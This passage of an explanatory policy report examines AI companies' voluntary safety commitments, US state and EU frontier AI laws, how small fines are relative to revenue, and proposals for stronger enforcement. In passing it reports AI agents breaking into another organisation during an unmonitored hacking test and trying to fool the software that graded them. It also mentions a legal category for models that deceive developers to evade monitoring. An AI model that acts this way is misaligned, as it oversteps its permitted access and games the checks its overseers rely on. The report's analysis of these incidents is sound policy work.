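OpenAI took a different approach in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say that it may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

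The clause resembles a strategy that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back as long as its rival always has and races forever after any breach. But such a threat deters only a rival that cares about it, and a developer careless enough to release a dangerous system without safeguards probably won't worry that OpenAI might loosen some of its own. In practice, the clause lets the least careful frontier developer influence OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

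In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The company had hoped its policy would encourage governments to make rules, but they had not done so as quickly as it expected. It also said that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports. The Future of Life Institute also credits the policy with commitments to outside audits.

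Anthropic's reasoning matches the case in which the leader slows down, its rival keeps racing, and the leader ends up with less. But in the same range of danger, there is another equilibrium in which the rival stops too. So the argument depends on a belief nobody had tested, that OpenAI, Google and the other rivals would keep racing. When OpenAI paused in the summer, Anthropic refused to follow, which is some evidence for Anthropic's view that rivals don't reciprocate.

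According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Institute points out that these offers take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Nobody has offered to go first, and the proposals leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

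Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September 2026 and publicly urged the industry to slow frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. A company can sincerely want a common rule while refusing to act alone, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a company that supports a rule because it expects it will never have to follow it.

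On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about catastrophic risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web covered it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the promise the company dropped in February. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI development to go faster. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

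The facts behind the accusation of hypocrisy are mostly public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself had told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Whether the company is a hypocrite depends on whether the race would be safer without it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model shows how a firm can rationally join a race it wishes nobody were running. But every competitor can use the same reasoning, so it gives no reason to trust Anthropic more than the others.

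### Could do better

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks, has published four editions of its index. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies against absolute standards in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

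| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety means preparing for systems that match or exceed people, including planning how to keep control of them. Every company's grade in this area is no higher than its overall grade, so the industry does worst on the danger its leaders talk about most. The Institute credits several companies with publishing fuller frameworks, but faults them for lacking numerical limits, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can override its internal safety advisory group. The Institute also found it unclear whether anyone at Google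 DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

The grades rely on what companies disclose, and the Institute says it has to assume that official reports are true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C does not reflect that incident. The reviewers also have known opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several panel members, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns. A panel of free-market economists would presumably have given higher grades, but there is less reason to think it would have ranked the companies differently.

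Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its open-weight models and can add the controls they need. Mistral also sees a risk in letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable complaint about indicators that reward central control, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full framework two years after promising one. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models, and they scored a little higher. The Institute reports that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them.

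Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and took the growing number of replies as a sign that they care. Five of the nine companies replied this time, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not, and its overall grade fell from D to F. A company that expects a bad grade can stop cooperating. Tegmark also signed the statement against Anthropic, whose C+ was the best grade his institute gave. Both judgments can be right if even the best company is inadequate, but they don't give other companies much reason to imitate Anthropic.

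### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

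1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

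These layers would have addressed several of OpenAI's failures that summer. An internal team checking the controls might have noticed that the hacking tests ran without a monitor, and employees could have taken their warnings to a board committee when executives dismissed them. Greg Brockman, who according to employees made many of OpenAI's everyday security decisions, signed the accord on the day the New York Times reported the ignored warnings.

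The accord depends on the companies doing what they signed. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its reports go to each company's own directors, who could legally ignore an auditor's findings. The accord also lets each company choose its speed, which is why Gan's model predicts only a limited benefit even from excellent audits.

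The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and people who welcomed the accord disagreed about what this meant. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu reads this as a declaration that the job was done. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), he also said that if they did this right, "we can win safely", so he wasn't disagreeing with the administration about whether to compete.

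Sacks reads the accord as a substitute for law, while Amodei reads it as a draft of one. The text is vague enough to support both readings, which probably helped six rivals and a president to sign it. Open Magazine reports that the administration was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October, commissioned a report on risks including the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways of reporting incidents. Some official follow-up therefore began within weeks, though neither a report nor a reporting system obliges a company to keep its commitments.

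### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither list includes xAI or Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

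The Paris text is more specific on some points. Developers commit to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build in ways to shut models down, "including during training and internal use", which covers models that customers never see. Signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of results and methods. Governments promise confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation.

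The Paris Call is weaker than the accord on outside testing. The accord calls for an independent auditor, but developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation only where it is appropriate, proportionate and consistent with their existing arrangements. A company could keep that promise without changing what it does. The Paris Call also sets no deadlines or shared risk limits, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

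The two agreements differ most in the role they give governments. Signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities, whereas Trump told companies to police themselves. The Paris Call is therefore partly a promise to obey rules, and its value depends on what those rules require. It also presents the Seoul commitments as its groundwork. Mistral was able to sign again even though it had not published the full framework it promised in Seoul.

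### What the promises have been good for

One argument for voluntary promises is that companies can make them quickly. The White House Accord came about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and when ChatGPT appeared during that time, lawmakers had to add rules for models they had barely considered. But companies can withdraw a promise as quickly as they make one. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to remove its commitment to pause, whereas a legislature would have had to debate repealing a safety law.

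The best argument for letting companies go first is that their promises can produce standards that legislators later adopt. No frontier safety framework existed before 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then each wrote one, the Seoul commitments spread the practice, and some laws now require companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Legislators would have found it much harder to invent the idea themselves, and a law written before anyone had tried it might have required the wrong things.

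A law that holds a company to its own safety framework gives the company a reason to promise less in it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but weakened their promises to pause. The approaching laws may have contributed to both changes. Anthropic gave other reasons for weakening its promise, and nobody has shown that lawyers prompted the change. Still, a regulator that relies on companies' own standards should expect them to write standards they can meet.

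The third defence is that promises let outsiders see when companies break them. Wang and colleagues could score companies on the White House commitments only because the companies had made them, and Anthropic's critics could compare its 2026 policy with its 2023 one. But this also makes companies that promise more easier to criticise. A company that promises a great deal and retreats attracts a statement with a thousand signatures, while one that never promised to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise. If executives conclude that ambitious promises are dangerous, they will make vaguer ones, and the conditions attached to outside testing in the Paris Call suggest that some have already reached that conclusion.

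Older industries have tried policing themselves, with and without a regulator behind them. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. Nuclear power companies had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors grade each plant, and chief executives hear how their plants compare with everyone else's. But a federal regulator could also close a plant, and every operator knew that one more accident might end the industry.

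AI companies have that last incentive only if they believe a disaster is likely enough to worry about. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms see the same danger, but the companies that signed these agreements disagree about it. Suppose that in the invented example one developer puts the hazard at 15% a year and the other at 2%. The first would pace if its rival did, but the second would race even if it were certain that its rival would keep every promise, so no voluntary agreement between them could last long.

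## What do today's laws require, and what happens to a company that breaks them?

A promise does little to restrain a developer that sees no danger, but a law can if breaking it costs more than obeying it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. The Californian and European laws already apply, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

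California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts most of its duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, about 300 times what GPT-3 took, and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

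1. Write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only its own staff use.
2. Publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and disclose how far outsiders were involved.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
4. Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
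5. Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, and the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

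New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds and nearly the same duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new state office can write rules that require further disclosures. Large developers must also register before operating a frontier model in the state, according to the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

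Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds an annual independent audit. The registration and whistleblower provisions take effect in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements in 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

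The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

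Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework, reporting to the Commission on each model and disclosing serious incidents. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. As Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Omnibus also enlarged the role of the Commission's AI Office. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the office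 now has sole oversight of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
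| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit 2028) | 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (enforcement 2 August 2026) | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

### Companies write the standard they must meet

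SB 53 lists ten topics that a company's framework must address, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it secures unreleased models against theft. The company decides what to write about each topic, and the law does not set a limit on risk or specify which tests to run. A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or fails to disclose what the law requires. New York and Illinois copied this design.

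Legislators took this approach because they don't know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design the precautions and gives officials some means of checking the results. Legislators can then use what the officials learn when they write later laws.

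People with quite different politics accept this reasoning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, the same free-market think tank as Rinehart's defence of competition, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 also allows for its definitions going out of date by requiring a state department to report every year, from January 2027, on whether they still cover the right companies. Those definitions include the threshold of 10^26 operations.

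Few people understand these laws, and they move among the organizations involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves make independent checking harder to arrange, but they don't discredit the report, which says that SB 53 should not be the last word.

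The design's weakness is that a company can write an undemanding framework. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model fails a certain test, while its rival promises only that senior executives will discuss the result. If both models fail and both developers keep training, only the first has broken its framework. These laws therefore set a common rule for disclosure but not for safety, and developers have as much reason as before to worry about being overtaken.

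A company can also weaken its framework later. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. Anthropic protected itself in another way, by publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and keeping its better-known policy, which then still contained the promise to pause, as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the promise from that policy, which it had never offered as its framework under the law.

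Publicity somewhat limits how little a company can promise, because journalists and rivals can read its framework. New York is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton whose staff will help the state review the frameworks. European law goes further. Companies that sign the code also write their own frameworks, but the AI Act itself requires them to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can tell a company that its framework is not good enough.

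### Eight minutes of revenue

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a calculation, and regulators have used versions of his reasoning ever since. Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that it is penalised and *F* the penalty. For a company that cares only about money, breaking the rule pays unless

*p* × *F* > *G*.

The maximum fine for a first violation in all three states is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws had higher maximum fines. California's was $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

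Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* recounts that New York had planned to fine companies up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Even a $30 million fine is less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the maximum European fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so it grows with the size of the company. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. But the AI Act counts turnover in the preceding financial year, which greatly lowers the maximum for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million.

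Suppose a company could save $100 million by skipping a safety measure that the law requires. The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be before skipping it stopped paying:

| Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in the three states) | 8 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (later violation in New York or Illinois) | 23 minutes | No chance is high enough |
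| $168 million (3% of a year at the 2025 rate) | 22 hours | 60% |
| $2.04 billion (3% of a year at the 2026 rate) | 11 days | 5% |

The American fines are better suited to enforcing paperwork. If a company would save $200,000 by not preparing a risk summary, a $1 million fine deters it as long as the chance of a penalty is above 20%. The fines are too small to enforce expensive duties, such as following a framework that calls for a three-month delay. They may also be too small to make a company report an embarrassing incident, since staying silent could be worth far more than $1 million to it.

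A company that breaks the law can lose more than the fine. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% fall in its share price costs its owners $1 billion, and an official finding that it lied about safety could easily cause a fall that large. Customers might also leave and staff resign. These losses belong in *F*, and they are the best reason to think that small fines could still change behaviour. But they depend on people caring about the violation, and companies have already survived plenty of bad publicity about safety. State prosecutors can also multiply a small fine by charging many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them.

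The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, which is more frightening than a fine because the developer could lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted. But a recall would also hurt every European business that relied on the model, so a developer may doubt that the Commission would order one.

### What SB 53 missed

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, and the law did not apply. California concluded that the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

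- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count.

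Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the damage evidently came nowhere near $1 billion. The description about deception fits best, because many of the agents were trying to fool the software that graded them. But a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents were taking part in a hacking test, or that their cheating didn't make a catastrophe more likely.

Lawmakers left this gap deliberately. The State Assembly's analysis lists a late amendment that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The amendment spares companies from reporting every strange thing a model does, but it fits badly with a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence before a disaster. American aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a crash. SB 53 lets an AI company keep most of its near misses to itself. Scott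 Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047.

Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The public will learn little even from the reports the state does receive, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

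In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking parts of SB 53 that do apply to it. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act by itself for long periods. The dispute suggests that companies can benefit from unclear wording when they write their own rules.

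The Midas Project complained again in September, after OpenAI released its first Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it is easy to check whether a document has been published. Neither complaint had led to a publicly announced penalty by early December. Nobody appears to have paid a fine under SB 53, and it is too early for anyone to have been fined under the New York and Illinois laws.

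### Which employees can speak up?

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report danger. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their being fired, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the complaints with directors every quarter. At OpenAI, such a channel might have brought the warnings of early 2026 to the directors even though executives dismissed them.

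SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a missing monitor while doing other work may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. To qualify on the second ground, someone worried about a badly monitored hacking test would have to connect it to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

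SB 53's protection also depends on whom employees tell. It covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, partly because of how one of them, Tomek Korbak, had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. SB 53 probably protects safety researchers, but METR is not among the recipients it lists. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report lawbreaking, but it too mainly protects reports to officials and superiors.

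Illinois copied California's protections, but according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), New York left them out. The European Commission has opened a confidential online tool for people who work with AI providers to report violations of the AI Act.

### Europe's first requests

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool, and says it may use its formal powers where those dialogues are not sufficient. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after its powers took effect. Under the Act, a company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules.

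On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations. The questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

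Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. If the exemption covers that prototype, European law doesn't constrain companies in a case where customers can't pressure them either. The Commission could still argue that a company that loses track of its prototypes is also managing the risks of its released models badly.

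The chance of a penalty, *p*, depends on how many people are checking for violations. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission does not seem to have fined anyone under these rules yet. Four months is a short time to investigate a company and hear its defence, so the lack of fines so far is weak evidence about whether it will issue any.

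### Older laws with larger penalties

So far, the most aggressive legal action against AI developers has relied largely on laws not written for AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

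A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everyone is entitled to, such as clean air or a passable road. American states have applied the idea to dangerous products, with mixed results. Paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint in California homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought the lower court had extended the idea too far.

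Deceiving consumers can also lead to large penalties under California's consumer protection laws. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson ended up owing the state $302 million in a case about pelvic mesh implants. A prosecutor seeking a large penalty against a large AI company therefore has good reason to consider these laws and not only SB 53, which California wrote for such companies.

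The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

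This gives some legal weight to voluntary commitments. A company may drop a promise, but if it tells customers that it monitors its models when it doesn't, the commission can call that deceptive. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order about privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating it. That is 5,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53, but the penalty came seven years after the order.

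Private groups cannot enforce the new state laws. New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen instead sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

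The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property, as California's unfair competition law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. The state's supreme court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted that an association could count staff time diverted to fighting the practice it was challenging. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that developing frontier AI is an unfair business practice. That would be a remarkable ruling for a trial court to make while legislatures are still asking companies for documentation.

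If the nonprofits did win, the order would stop five competitors at once, which none of the new American laws does. No company would then lose ground to the other four by obeying. The order would not stop Mistral, DeepSeek or any other developer the nonprofits did not sue.

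## What stronger enforcement is proposed, and how would it change a company's choices?

Stopping five developers with a court order would be a crude way to create a common rule, and legislators and researchers have proposed more carefully designed ones. Several go much further than the laws in force. How well each would work depends on which part of a company's calculation it changes: the cost of safety, the share of the harm the company bears, the reward for being first, or the penalty it expects for breaking a rule.

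### Permission before release

Under an approval system, a developer cannot release a frontier model until a regulator agrees that it is safe enough. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An AI developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases and suggests that AI regulators could use them too.

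Requiring approval before release would make a company willing to spend more on safety, because it couldn't sell a system without doing the required work. In the hypothetical example, a system would earn its developer $1 billion, and the developer would bear $5 billion of the losses from a $50 billion accident. The company would release the system at a 10% risk of an accident, although society would want the risk below 2%. Without a regulator, the company would spend at most $400 million to cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because that is how much the cut would reduce its expected losses. If a regulator forbade any release above 2%, the company would spend up to $900 million, because the same cut would let it earn $1 billion at an expected loss of $100 million.

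This works only if the regulator can tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk, which nobody can yet do for a rare AI disaster. A safety case can also be persuasive and wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. An official inquiry found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A reliable alignment method would make an AI safety case easier to write and check, because the developer would mainly have to show that it had applied the method properly.

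Regulators can also be too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous product gets the blame for it, while few people notice the harm done by delaying a good one. The US Food and Drug Administration did not approve the heart drug propranolol for angina until 1973, about eight years after it went on sale in Britain. Requiring approval only for the most capable models would limit such delays and spare small companies the expense of a long application.

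A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes earlier checkpoints. Developers would need a safety case before moving to each new stage of development, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse a new training run or a request to give a system wider permissions. The proposal is for a single national project, but a regulator could apply the same checkpoints to private companies.

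### A ceiling that rises

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the group recommends, not what it predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that he partly wrote, though he is not listed as an author. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only in data centres that both the United States and China monitor, and only below a ceiling on capability. The two governments would raise the ceiling together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the most brilliant people, and spend roughly ten years using AI systems at that level to solve alignment.

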